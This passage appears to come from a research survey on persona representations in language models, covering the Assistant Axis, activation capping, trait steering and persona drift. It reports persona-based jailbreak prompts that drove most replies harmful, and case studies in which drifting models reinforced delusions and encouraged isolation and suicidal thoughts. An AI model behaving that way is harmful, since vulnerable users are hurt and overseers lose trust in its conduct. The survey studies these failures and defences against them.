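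Zeng and colleagues tested far more combinations at a higher strength, steering Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. They added both vectors at layer 20 with α = 2.5 and compared each trait's score with its highest score when steered alone. A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points. It is dominant if one trait stays at 50 or above while the other loses more than 20 points, and destructive if both lose more than 20.

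| Labels of the two traits | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Only 64 of the 171 pairs combined successfully. The average cosine was 0.13 for constructive pairs, −0.02 for dominant pairs and 0.24 for destructive ones. The dominant pairs had the average closest to zero, whereas one would expect the constructive pairs to have it if near-orthogonality guaranteed independence. This does not prove that any particular orthogonal pair interfered, because large positive and negative cosines can cancel out in an average. Cosines of both signs occur among other traits in *ORBIT*, where the vectors for a concise and an expert tone have a cosine of −0.45, and those for a casual and an empathetic tone have one of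 0.46. Cosines for the individual pairs in the audit would show whether nearly orthogonal pairs interfered.

Some of the destructive pairs may have failed because the combined steering was too strong. Adding two equally long vectors at right angles moves the activation 41% further than adding one alone, and vectors that point in similar directions move it further still. Angry with evil and evil with sarcastic were both destructive, though their tones seem compatible. Halving both strengths would show whether these traits conflict, but every pair was run at full strength. The audit's pair labels also don't account for coherence, so both scores could fall just because the text became incoherent.

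Zeng and colleagues argue that natural traits act as anchors, since no pair that included one was destructive. The evidence covers only three natural traits, each of which appears in 16 of the 48 mixed pairs. The model also shows a natural trait without steering, so the trait may persist even if the steering fails.

Another reason vectors that work alone can fail together is that researchers usually estimate each one from unsteered activations. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* explains that adding a vector at an early layer shifts the activations in later layers, where the next vector may no longer point towards its trait.

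Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to separate two related traits by changing the coordinates. They wanted a model that was warm but not sycophantic, as a therapist should be. Without steering, it scored 61.5 for warmth and 85.0 for sycophancy. Steering against sycophancy lowered sycophancy to 46.0 but also cut warmth to 26.5, and adding the warmth vector raised warmth only to 30.0.

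Ogasawara and colleagues then gave each trait its own coordinate, so that changing one coordinate did not change the other. Warmth rose to 42.0 or 43.0, depending on the version, while sycophancy stayed at 51.5, the same as with plain addition. In their formulas, a change in one coordinate converts back into a multiple of the original trait vector, so the improvement seems to come from better-chosen amounts of the same vectors, not from new directions. Warmth was still at least 18 points below its unsteered level. They suggest that some warmth is inseparable from sycophancy, which is plausible, since a reply that stops agreeing with the user may well seem less warm.

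## The axis between the default Assistant and other characters

A trait vector covers one disposition, so it can't show how whole characters differ inside a model or where the default Assistant stands among them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 275 roles and compared the activations with those from the models' ordinary replies. In all three, characters differed most along a line running roughly from theatrical or ghostly figures to professional ones, with the default Assistant near the professional end. Steering the models along a similar line changed how readily they gave up their identity as an AI. A model's position on the line shows much more about how far it is from the default Assistant than about which character has replaced it.

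### From roles to a persona space

The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help write a list of roles and five system prompts for each role. The roles included editor, gamer, oracle and hive. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. The questions were ones that characters could answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. For the default Assistant, each model answered the same questions once without a system prompt and again under four prompts that told it to behave normally.

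GPT-4.1-mini then labeled each reply by how far it took on its role. In a "fully role-playing" reply, the model assumed the role without mentioning that it was an AI. In a "somewhat role-playing" reply, it still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. For each combination of role and label with at least ten replies, the researchers averaged the middle layer's activations over all the reply tokens to get a role vector. One role can therefore have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

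Lu and colleagues subtracted the overall average from the role vectors, then ran a principal component analysis to get what they call "persona space". Cintas and colleagues used the same method to reduce the dimensions of their activations.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components that explain 70% of their variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
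| Roles at one end of the first component | bohemian, bard | bohemian, wanderer | ghost, hermit |
| Roles at the other end | engineer | evaluator, examiner | consultant, reviewer |

These are small numbers of components for hundreds of role vectors, partly because every role answered the same questions and averaging removes most of the variation between questions. In 18,777 replies to ordinary users, the persona components explained 19.4–33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies. Comparing the persona components' share with the share explained by the same number of components computed from unrelated text would show whether it is large.

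### The default Assistant near one end

The first component was very similar across models. How strongly each role aligned with it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Later components were less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two models. In Gemma, it ran from informal to systematic roles.

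The researchers left the default Assistant out of the component analysis, so it could have fallen anywhere. They measured its position along each component on a scale from 0 to 1, with the two most extreme role vectors at the ends. It was 0.03 from one end on the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine.

The way the role vectors were built may have contributed to this result. There are more vectors than the 275 roles, so at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen supplied both a "fully" and a "somewhat" version. These two versions differ in whether the model still calls itself an AI, so the input to the analysis already contains some variation between Assistant and character. Repeating the analysis with only the fully role-playing vectors would show how much this affects the result.

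A parallel analysis of 240 traits did not have such pairs. Its first component also had traits expected of an Assistant, such as conscientious and calm, at one end, with flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. As in Frising and Balcells' test with adjectives, the contrast may partly be between praise and criticism.

### A difference of means

Lu and colleagues did most of their experiments with a direction that is simpler to compute than the first component. The Assistant Axis is

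a = μ_default − μ_roles,

where μ_default is the average activation over the default replies and μ_roles is the average of the fully role-playing role vectors. They computed it separately at every layer. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.60 at all layers and above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. This is far closer than chance would produce, but the axis could also reflect other differences between the two sets of replies. For example, the role replies all followed an instruction to play someone, unlike the default replies. The judge's filter added another difference by keeping only role replies that never mention being an AI.

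*Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on persona vectors, treats the axis and the first component as the same thing, but they can differ. Suppose three roles have average activations of (−4, 0), (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the default Assistant's is (0, 3). The roles differ only in the first number, so the first component runs along it, and the Assistant lies in the middle. The Assistant Axis is the Assistant's average minus the average of the roles, which is (0, 3), at a right angle to the first component. The discovery was that the Assistant lay near one end of the largest difference between characters. The existence of an Assistant Axis is not a discovery, because subtracting two averages gives one in any model.

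This did not hold in a fourth chat model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the default Assistant did not lie at one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for other models. The original abstract of *The Assistant Axis* calls the axis the leading component of persona space, while the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML introduces it only as an axis in activation space.

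### How much depends on the chosen roles

Principal components depend on which roles the researchers choose. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) reused the 240 questions with 75 social roles, ranging from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. They sorted the roles into five levels, from individuals to nations and global bodies, and subtracted the average activation of the two lowest levels from that of the two highest. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.97 with the first principal component in Qwen3-8B and 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis.

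With these roles, the largest difference was therefore social scale, and the default Assistant lay near the third level in Qwen and the fourth in Llama. This is compatible with the earlier result, since Qin and colleagues' list contains no ghosts or bards. It also resembles Lu and colleagues' second component, which ran from collective to individual. But it means that the main axis of persona variation depends on the list of roles as well as on the model. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), another set of personas produced a first component that ran between refusal and frustration.

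Qin and colleagues also ran a control that the Assistant Axis lacks. A role vector averages over the reply, so it may reflect the reply's words more than the character. They therefore gave the model the same reply text after different role prompts. The order of the roles along the scale barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96, so the wording of the replies can't explain that order. However, a related experiment used matched roles and controlled for emotion and formality. In Qwen, social scale explained 94% of the remaining variation at the end of the role prompt but only 4% over the identical replies. For Llama, the figures were 74% and 15%. The role's effect on the activations was therefore consistent, but small once the words were the same.

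Running default and role prompts over identical replies would show how much of the Assistant Axis reflects the wording of the replies. Some of the axis may also reflect genre, since *Many Are My Names* (2026) presents evidence from sparse features that models distinguish the Assistant from role-play using some of the same mechanisms that distinguish it from storytelling.

Layers and filters seem to matter less for the geometry. Qin and colleagues' ordering held when they changed the layer, prompt or quality filter. The published check of the Assistant Axis across layers covers its cosine with the first component. Lu and colleagues ran the main steering and drift measurements only at the middle layer, and don't report how those measurements change with a second judge of role-playing.

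### Traces before chat training

Of the three main models, only Gemma has a public base version (the model before chat training). Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's replies through this base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default replies again projected to one end of the first component. They conclude that the base model probably already contains these dimensions, and that the chat model inherits them.

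The test shows that the base model distinguishes the characters' texts when it reads them, but the chat model wrote those texts. The researchers also report that each role's vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This probably reflects a large average activation shared by all roles, since the components, which the researchers computed after subtracting that average, match less closely.

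Steering gives better evidence about what a base model would write. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis from each model's chat version. The models continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each combination of opening and steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant made them mention supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, more often, and spiritual or religious purposes less often. It also made their self-descriptions more agreeable. Gemma's self-descriptions also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open.

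Chat training therefore seems to build the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model can already write. The base models may also have learned something about AI assistants directly, since web text from before their release could have included chatbot conversations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that single traits also have origins in pre-training. Vectors from early in pre-training still steered the finished chat models, although early vectors for "evil" had almost no effect in one of them.

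### Steering away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis affects a chat model's identity, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models typically adopt these roles but still describe themselves as an AI. They combined four system prompts per role with five questions, such as "Who are you?", and added a multiple of the axis at every token in a middle layer. They used DeepSeek-V3 to classify each reply as coming from the Assistant or from someone else.

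Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to drop the Assistant identity. Qwen tended to replace it with an invented human life. Its response to an economist prompt gave its developer as its origin without steering, and São Paulo as its birthplace with steering. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, while Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama both shifted to a mystical, theatrical style.

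Like Zeng and colleagues' audit, the published comparison lacks random vectors, so the cause of the strange style at high strengths is uncertain. Steering with the first component had similar effects, but the two directions overlap too much for this to serve as a control.

One experiment used 1,100 adversarial prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, 65.3–88.5% of replies were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5–4.5% when the same kind of question came without the persona. Steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate significantly, mostly by replacing harmful replies with harmless answers rather than refusals, while steering away raised it slightly. A human evaluator agreed with the judge's labels on 91.6% of 200 replies.

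### Drift by kind of conversation

A model may also move away from the Assistant end when nobody tells it to play a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. To measure it, they had other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. They then projected the average activation of the replies at each turn onto the axis.

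Replies stayed mostly within the Assistant's range in conversations about coding or writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern appeared in all three models with all three simulated users, although Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks and Llama drifted most when discussing philosophy.

A reply's position on the axis depended mostly on the user message just before it, rather than shifting gradually over the conversation, as "drift" suggests. The researchers converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used it to predict the next reply's position. The embeddings accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Replies stayed near the Assistant end after requests for checklists,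 edits or technical explanations, and moved away from it after emotional disclosures, demands to describe inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice.

Much of the movement may therefore be an ordinary response to a change of subject and tone. A good reply to someone in distress should sound different from a reply about code, so a low projection isn't a fault in itself. The simulated users also weren't neutral, because their instructions gave the purpose of the role-play as "evoking interesting persona behavior". The instructions were the same for all four subjects, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the experiment can't show how often real conversations drift.

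Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis predicts harm by having the models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then asking a harmful one. The first reply's position correlated at 0.39–0.52 with the rate of harmful second replies, so it accounted for about 15–27% of the variation. First replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But the test used assigned roles, so it doesn't measure the effect of unprompted drift.

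The evidence for that effect comes from three case studies, in which simulated users were in distress or increasingly believed they had discovered a conscious AI. As the projections onto the axis fell, the models reinforced the delusion and encouraged social isolation and, in one conversation, suicidal thoughts. Drift and harm occurred together in these conversations, but the users' messages were also becoming more extreme and could have caused both.

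In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found changes even in coding, where Lu and colleagues had seen little drift. They copied the context of a real coding session at 12 points and, in each copy, asked the model to set the task aside and answer a personal question. A model that normally denies having preferences might then name Python as its favourite language. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the replies sounded like the trained assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

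The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured replies about code, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself. Ding and colleagues also measured only behaviour, and their scale counts a stated preference as drift, which is much milder than the harms in the case studies. Agreement between judges was moderate (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The drop often appeared at the first measurement and did not grow steadily, and unrelated coding sessions had about the same effect. One short exchange reminding the model of its role largely restored the usual style, so recent context had a strong influence here too.

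### Activation capping

To keep models near the Assistant end, Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls too low:

h′ = h − min(v · h − τ, 0) v,

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the threshold. Despite its name, the method sets a lower limit. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. The activation (4, 2) has a projection of 4, so it stays as it is. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, so capping adds 1 × v and gives (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is exactly 3. Ju and colleagues' edits followed the same principle, but with a trained classifier in place of the axis.

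The researchers set τ from the projections of 912,000 earlier replies, most of them written under role or trait prompts. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and several ranges of layers, looking for settings that reduced harmful replies without lowering scores on four benchmarks. Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings used the 25th percentile at layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56–71 of 80 in Llama, well after the middle layer used to map persona space. The researchers do not report capping results for Gemma.

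It is unclear what the 25th percentile means here. Lu and colleagues say that the average Assistant reply also lies near it. If higher projections are more Assistant-like, as the formula requires, three quarters of the replies would be more Assistant-like than the average Assistant reply, which is hard to reconcile with the Assistant's place near the end of persona space. They may have counted the percentile down from the highest projection, which would make the limit much stricter.

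With these settings, harmful replies to the adversarial prompts fell by nearly 60%. The initial rates were 65.3–88.5%, so a reduction of that size would leave about 26–35% of replies harmful. Lu and colleagues report no overall loss of performance on benchmarks of instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). A few settings slightly improved some scores.

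The researchers appear to have chosen the settings on the same tests they used to report results, so performance on new prompts could be somewhat worse. The benchmarks also leave out role-play and fiction, the abilities that a limit on non-Assistant activations seems most likely to damage. In one case study, the capped Qwen still accepted a role but refused unethical requests or offered alternatives, which suggests that capping does not remove role-play altogether.

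When the researchers replayed the other case studies with capping, the models questioned the delusions and directed isolated users towards other people. The researchers reused the original user messages word for word, but a real user might have responded differently to the better replies, so the replays test individual replies more than the course of a conversation. Capping along the first component reduced harmful replies less than capping along the Assistant Axis, which indicates that the choice of direction matters even when the directions are similar.

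### One axis and many characters

The axis measures how far a model is from its default Assistant character, but not which character it has taken on. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful replies. Steering both models in the same direction gave Qwen a human biography and Gemma a nonhuman name. A monitor that used only this axis would raise the same alarm for a harmless bard and a dangerous character at the same distance.

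Other components carry some of the information that the axis misses, but representing even one kind of harmful character may require several directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examined Qwen2.5 models that had learned harmful behaviour from different training data. Training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code produced directions that partly overlapped, but most of each direction was specific to its source. The paper therefore describes the misaligned persona as a partly shared subspace with several directions, rather than a single axis.

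Lu and colleagues acknowledge that treating the Assistant as one straight line is probably too simple, and that parts of the persona may exist only in the model's weights. They worked only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines whether the axis has the same direction and scale in other languages.

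## Attention heads, neurons and sparse features that carry a persona

Trait vectors and the Assistant Axis are directions in the whole residual stream. Researchers have also looked for smaller parts of the network that might carry a persona, such as single attention heads, MLP neurons, sparse autoencoder features and subsets of the weights. Changing a few of these can bring out or suppress a trait about as well as a trait vector, sometimes with less damage to the text. But researchers have systematically tested whether removing the units removes the trait only for attention heads, so there is much better evidence that these parts are sufficient to produce a trait than that they are necessary for it.

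### Locating one layer and three heads

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) starts from the problem that strong steering makes text incoherent. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B was prompted to be humorous and asked about recycling. An LLM judge gave the unsteered reply 88 out of 100 for humour and 78 for coherence. Adding the humour vector at strength α = 1 raised humour to 91 but cut coherence to 46, and at α = 1.5 coherence fell to 11. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

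Izawa and colleagues suspected that a difference-of-means vector from the residual stream picks up a lot of unrelated information, so they looked for the components that write each trait into the stream in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used six traits, which they call personas: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and defeatism (the "loser" persona). For each, they built difference-of-means vectors at the input and output of every attention and MLP component.

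To find which layer writes a trait's direction, researchers computed the cosine similarity between the trait's vectors at different depths. The direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply after attention layer 20 in Qwen and 14 in Llama, then stayed almost constant to the end. This suggests that one attention layer in each model writes most of the final direction. In Llama, activations on ordinary text didn't turn at the same point, so the turn seems specific to the traits. In Qwen, the patterns for traits and ordinary text were partly alike.

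As a check, the researchers added each component's own trait vector to its output at α = 2.5. Trait scores rose substantially only around the attention layers they had identified. But the vectors differ in length, so scaling them to equal length would show whether these layers have a special role or just a large output.

To find the heads, they used the fact that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions. The layer's trait vector v is therefore the sum of one vector per head, and each head gets the score

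s_i = v_i · v.

The scores add up to ‖v‖², so each one measures how much a head contributes to the total. Suppose three heads contribute (3, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). Their sum is (2, 2), with a squared length of 8, and their scores are 8, 4 and −4. The third score is negative because that head partly cancels the other two.

Heads 3, 5 and 28 scored highest in Qwen's layer 20, and heads 24, 30 and 32 scored highest in Llama's layer 14. Izawa and colleagues call these "style modulation heads". Ranking by cosine similarity picked out the same heads, so their high scores aren't due only to large outputs. Izawa and colleagues describe them as the top contributors for every trait, but their steering experiments on hallucination in Qwen use layer 19 and heads 8, 9 and 11.

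### Steering through the heads

The researchers then compared steering at the heads with steering the residual stream, both to bring out a trait under a neutral prompt and to suppress one that the prompt called for. At each site they tried many steering strengths and averaged the trait control achieved while coherence stayed at 80 or above. The table gives the more conservative of their two versions of this score. In the suppression columns, a higher score means less of the trait remained. Each cell gives the score for the residual stream just after attention, then the score for the three heads.

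| Trait | Bring out, Qwen | Bring out, Llama | Suppress, Qwen | Suppress, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.8 / 2.3 | 4.7 / 6.1 | 97.6 / 100.0 | 54.2 / 99.8 |
| Sycophancy | 19.9 / 31.5 | 17.9 / 23.0 | 83.8 / 90.1 | 52.6 / 90.6 |
| Hallucination | 42.8 / 59.8 | 33.0 / 25.6 | 41.7 / 62.6 | 41.8 / 89.2 |
| Humour | 12.4 / 40.8 | 20.1 / 47.1 | 88.5 / 100.0 | 80.7 / 100.0 |
| Defeatism | 8.5 / 9.5 | 20.5 / 23.2 | 97.6 / 99.6 | 89.7 / 99.4 |
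| Passion | 92.2 / 92.8 | 90.5 / 93.1 | 66.9 / 73.5 | 59.1 / 72.0 |

The heads did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. In 21 of them, the residual stream after attention did better than the more usual site after the MLP. The gains from using the heads were largest for humour and for suppressing traits in Llama, while the heads hardly helped with defeatism. Neither method could make the models evil while keeping the text coherent.

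Some styles may also lower the coherence score. Human annotators noticed that low-coherence replies often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially when they were passionate, humorous or sycophantic. The annotators agreed with the judge in 92% of coherence comparisons, but each comparison paired a reply scoring above 80 with one scoring 10–30, so most should have been easy.

Izawa and colleagues present their result as an answer to the question of where to steer. In these two models, however, each head's output passes through a fixed linear map and is then simply added to the residual stream. Adding α times the trait vector to three heads therefore adds

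α(v₃ + v₅ + v₂₈)

to the stream after layer 20's attention. Adding that sum directly to the stream would have exactly the same effect, without touching any head. The experiment really compares two vectors at the same point, and the vector from the three heads works better because it leaves out what the other heads and earlier layers contribute. That is a useful way to clean up a trait vector, but it doesn't show that the trait resides in the heads.

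### Removing the heads

Ablation is a better test of whether the traits depend on the heads. The researchers prompted Qwen to show the trait and set the outputs of its high-scoring heads to zero at every token, first in layer 20 and then also in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply. Removing random heads had no such effect, and removing high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18 had very little effect. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. A similar test in Llama gave the same pattern.

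This is good evidence that prompted traits depend on a small group of heads, but the group spans three layers and is larger than the three heads used for steering. The heads may only carry style instructions from the system prompt to the reply, without representing the trait itself. Poonia and Jain's patching results, in which middle attention layers seemed to read the identity word from the prompt, fit this explanation. Scores on an instruction-following test held up when the researchers removed the heads in layers 20 and 15, which rules out a general failure to follow instructions but not a failure limited to style instructions. Removing the same heads from a model trained to be humorous without any prompt would help show whether they represent the trait or only carry the instruction.

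Localisation is also weaker in the two larger models that Izawa and colleagues tested. In Gemma 3 12B, steering the attention output worked at six or more layers. In Qwen3 30B, it worked at layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer depended on the trait. The researchers suggest that larger models spread the same function over more layers, but these models also differ in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

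### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Heads and neurons are parts of the network that exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and one of them can serve many purposes. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own set of directions from a large collection of activations. In simplified form, it computes

z = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder, W_enc, turns the activation h into a long list z of feature strengths. The decoder, W_dec, uses those strengths and one direction per feature to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most entries of z at zero.

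The second requirement separates the features. Suppose an autoencoder for two-number activations has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could represent the activation (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, but twice the third gives the same result with only one feature. If (0.6, 0.8) tends to be active when the model sounds like a teacher, the autoencoder has isolated a possible teacher feature. Researchers have to label the feature themselves, based on the text that activates it or on what happens when they add its direction to the stream.

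### What role-play personas share with the Assistant

*Many Are My Names* uses such features to compare three kinds of writing by Gemma 3 4B: ordinary replies by the Assistant, replies in a role, and stories. The four roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a talking dog. The researchers collected 42,500 samples, most built around an emotion a user or character expressed. They examined layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34, both at the tokens between the user's turn and the reply and at the words "you" and "I".

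They kept features that appeared consistently, differed between the settings and survived rewording of the prompt. They then steered with each feature in both directions on 12 prompts, and an LLM judge described what had changed. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at layers 9, 17 and 22. Few of the features at layer 9 gave the text a particular tone or subject, but such features were common at layers 17 and 22, where the dog, for example, had features for "childlike" and "young child".

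The Assistant and the role-play personas shared 30, 44 and 24 features at the three layers, while the Assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. Some of the features shared with the personas produced behaviour typical of an assistant. One of these, which made the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and every persona. A feature for being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 11–68% of each persona's samples but at most 2.2% of stories. The paper concludes that a persona keeps a core of Assistant features and adds its own content, whereas a character in a story lacks that core.

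The design exaggerates the contrast with stories. Two thirds of the role-play samples used the same user messages as the Assistant samples and changed only the system prompt, while the story prompts asked for a story with an emotional character in it. A feature for comforting upset users could therefore activate because of the user's message, regardless of who is replying. A fairer comparison would have a story character answer the same messages. The Gemma feature is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence for a shared core.

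Two features at layer 9 seemed to separate immersed writing, which the paper calls "Immersive Simulation Mode", from the Assistant's more detached voice. One was active in every story and nearly every reply by the janitor, robot and dog, but in only 4.3% of Assistant samples. It was active in only 45% of replies by the teacher, the persona whose features most resembled the Assistant's. Strengthening this feature made the writing more literary, and suppressing it brought back the Assistant's usual phrasing. Among ordinary Assistant replies, it was most often active when the user expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), and some of those replies became theatrical. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar feature at layer 15, which was active in all or nearly all role-play samples and in none of the Assistant's.

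A consistent change in the text under steering is not enough by itself to establish what a feature does, because many random directions also produce one. Of 50 random directions in each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 met the same steering criterion as the real features. None of them brought out the Assistant, though, and most of their effects appeared in only some kinds of prompt, so this control does not undermine the Assistant-related results.

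The paper doesn't test whether its immersion features are necessary for the mode. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it, perhaps because other features carried the same information. The paper therefore says that the immersion features should not be read as necessary, sufficient or a complete account of the mode.

### Steering the Big Five with features

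Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, used autoencoder features to control Big Five traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They generated 12,000 social-media status updates with different levels of each trait. They averaged the layer 19 activations separately for high and low levels, then passed both averages through an autoencoder with 32,768 features. The features that differed most between the two averages became candidates for steering. To strengthen a trait, they added the features stronger in the high group and subtracted those stronger in the low group, weighting each by the size of its difference.

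Averaging activations before encoding them can miss features. Suppose a feature's strength is max(0, h − 1), and the activation h is 0 for one example and 2 for another. The average activation is 1, so the feature's strength computed from that average is zero, even though its average strength over the two examples is 0.5. A feature that is active on only some extraverted posts could disappear this way.

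Courtis and Hu searched for the number of features and the steering strength that best balanced trait expression and MMLU performance. They then asked LLMs and people to pick the steered entry from pairs of journal entries. A pair counted as correct only if the judges picked the steered entry more than 80% of the time.

| Trait | Correct, LLM judges | Correct, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
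| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

Openness was also unusual in another test that compared the text with examples of each trait. Steering against openness made the text more similar to the open examples than steering towards it did. Courtis and Hu suggest that the model may already be so open that there is little to add.

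They interpret the number of features as a sign of how widely the model distributes a trait. The best setting for extraversion used nine features that raise it and four that lower it, while the best setting for openness used 25 that raise it. But 25 was the upper limit of the initial search, so the best number for openness could be higher. The counts also depend on the autoencoder, because one with more features may split a trait more finely.

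Language quality limited how strongly the model could be steered. Increasing neuroticism from 0 to 30 in steps of 10 made the text much less coherent above 20. The search found a best strength of about 18–20 for neuroticism, close to the point where coherence dropped. An entry steered towards conscientiousness already repeats itself, with the writer staring at "these spreadsheets and spreadsheets". Scoring coherence directly during the search might have led to lower strengths, since Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores can remain stable while text becomes incoherent. The study also didn't compare the results with steering randomly chosen features. That comparison matters most for neuroticism, because degraded text can sound distressed.

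### Neurons that depend on the situation

In this work, a neuron is one number computed inside an MLP before the MLP adds its output to the stream. Deng and colleagues introduced neuron-based personality trait induction in 2024, along with PersonalityBench. Their method is the one in the "changing selected neurons" row of Feng and colleagues' comparison, and it uses the same set of neurons for a trait in every situation. In *Beyond Static Personas* (2026), Wei, Li and colleagues argue that the relevant neurons depend on the subject of the conversation, and they built IRIS, a method that accounts for this.

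IRIS first has the model answer questions on 30 topics under prompts for both ends of a trait. For every neuron and topic, it calculates

ΔP = P(active | one end) − P(active | other end),

where P is the share of reply tokens for which the neuron's activation is above zero. A difference of more than 10 percentage points in either direction makes it a "situational persona neuron". Most of these neurons were in the middle layers. When a new question arrives, IRIS compares the model's activity with the stored patterns and gives each topic a weight e. For each topic in which the neuron supports the target end, it then adds

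e · γ · a₉₅ · f(ΔP), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(|x| − 0.15))).

Here γ sets the overall strength, and a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's earlier activations. For example, if γ = 1.4 and a neuron has ΔP = 0.30, a₉₅ = 2 and topics with a total weight of 1, its activation rises by about 2.3. IRIS also switches off neurons for the opposite end if their topic's weight exceeds 0.10.

The published formula for the weights can hardly single out a topic, because it applies a softmax (which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1) to cosine similarities, which can't exceed 1. Even if one topic matched perfectly and the other 29 had a similarity of zero, the matching topic's weight would be only 0.086. That is too low to switch off any opposing neurons, so the actual program may sharpen the weights in a step missing from the formula.

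The evidence that situations matter also has a weakness, because the cut-off for selecting neurons can exaggerate differences between topics. Wei and colleagues compared topics by setting every neuron outside a topic's selected group to zero, and found that two topics within one trait could be as far apart as two different traits. A neuron just above the 10-point cut-off in one topic and just below it in another adds to this distance, even if its behaviour barely differs. Repeating the selection with different questions on the same topic would show how much of the distance is noise.

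On PersonalityBench with Llama 3 8B, IRIS averaged 9.59 out of 10 and the 2024 method averaged 9.43. On a new benchmark covering all 30 topics, the scores were 9.26 and 9.09. Five human raters compared four methods and ranked IRIS first in 35.4% of cases and the 2024 method first in 19.1%. These improvements are modest. Both neuron methods also use a personality prompt, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the neurons.

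Feng and colleagues' trait vectors scored 9.60 with the same model on the same benchmark. The two papers report identical scores for fine-tuning, prompting and the 2024 method, so their results are reasonably comparable. Selecting neurons by situation and adding one vector to the residual stream scored almost the same on this nearly saturated benchmark, which gives no reason to think that neurons are a better place to look for a trait.

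### Keeping only some of the weights

Activations change with every token, whereas a persona could also depend on which connections between neurons the model uses. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) looks for such connections by pruning, which means setting weights to zero. The researchers run text for one persona through the model and record the average size of each input to a layer. They then score the connection from input j to output i as

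S_ij = |w_ij| · A_j,

where w_ij is its weight and A_j the average size of the input. For every output, they keep the connections with the highest scores.

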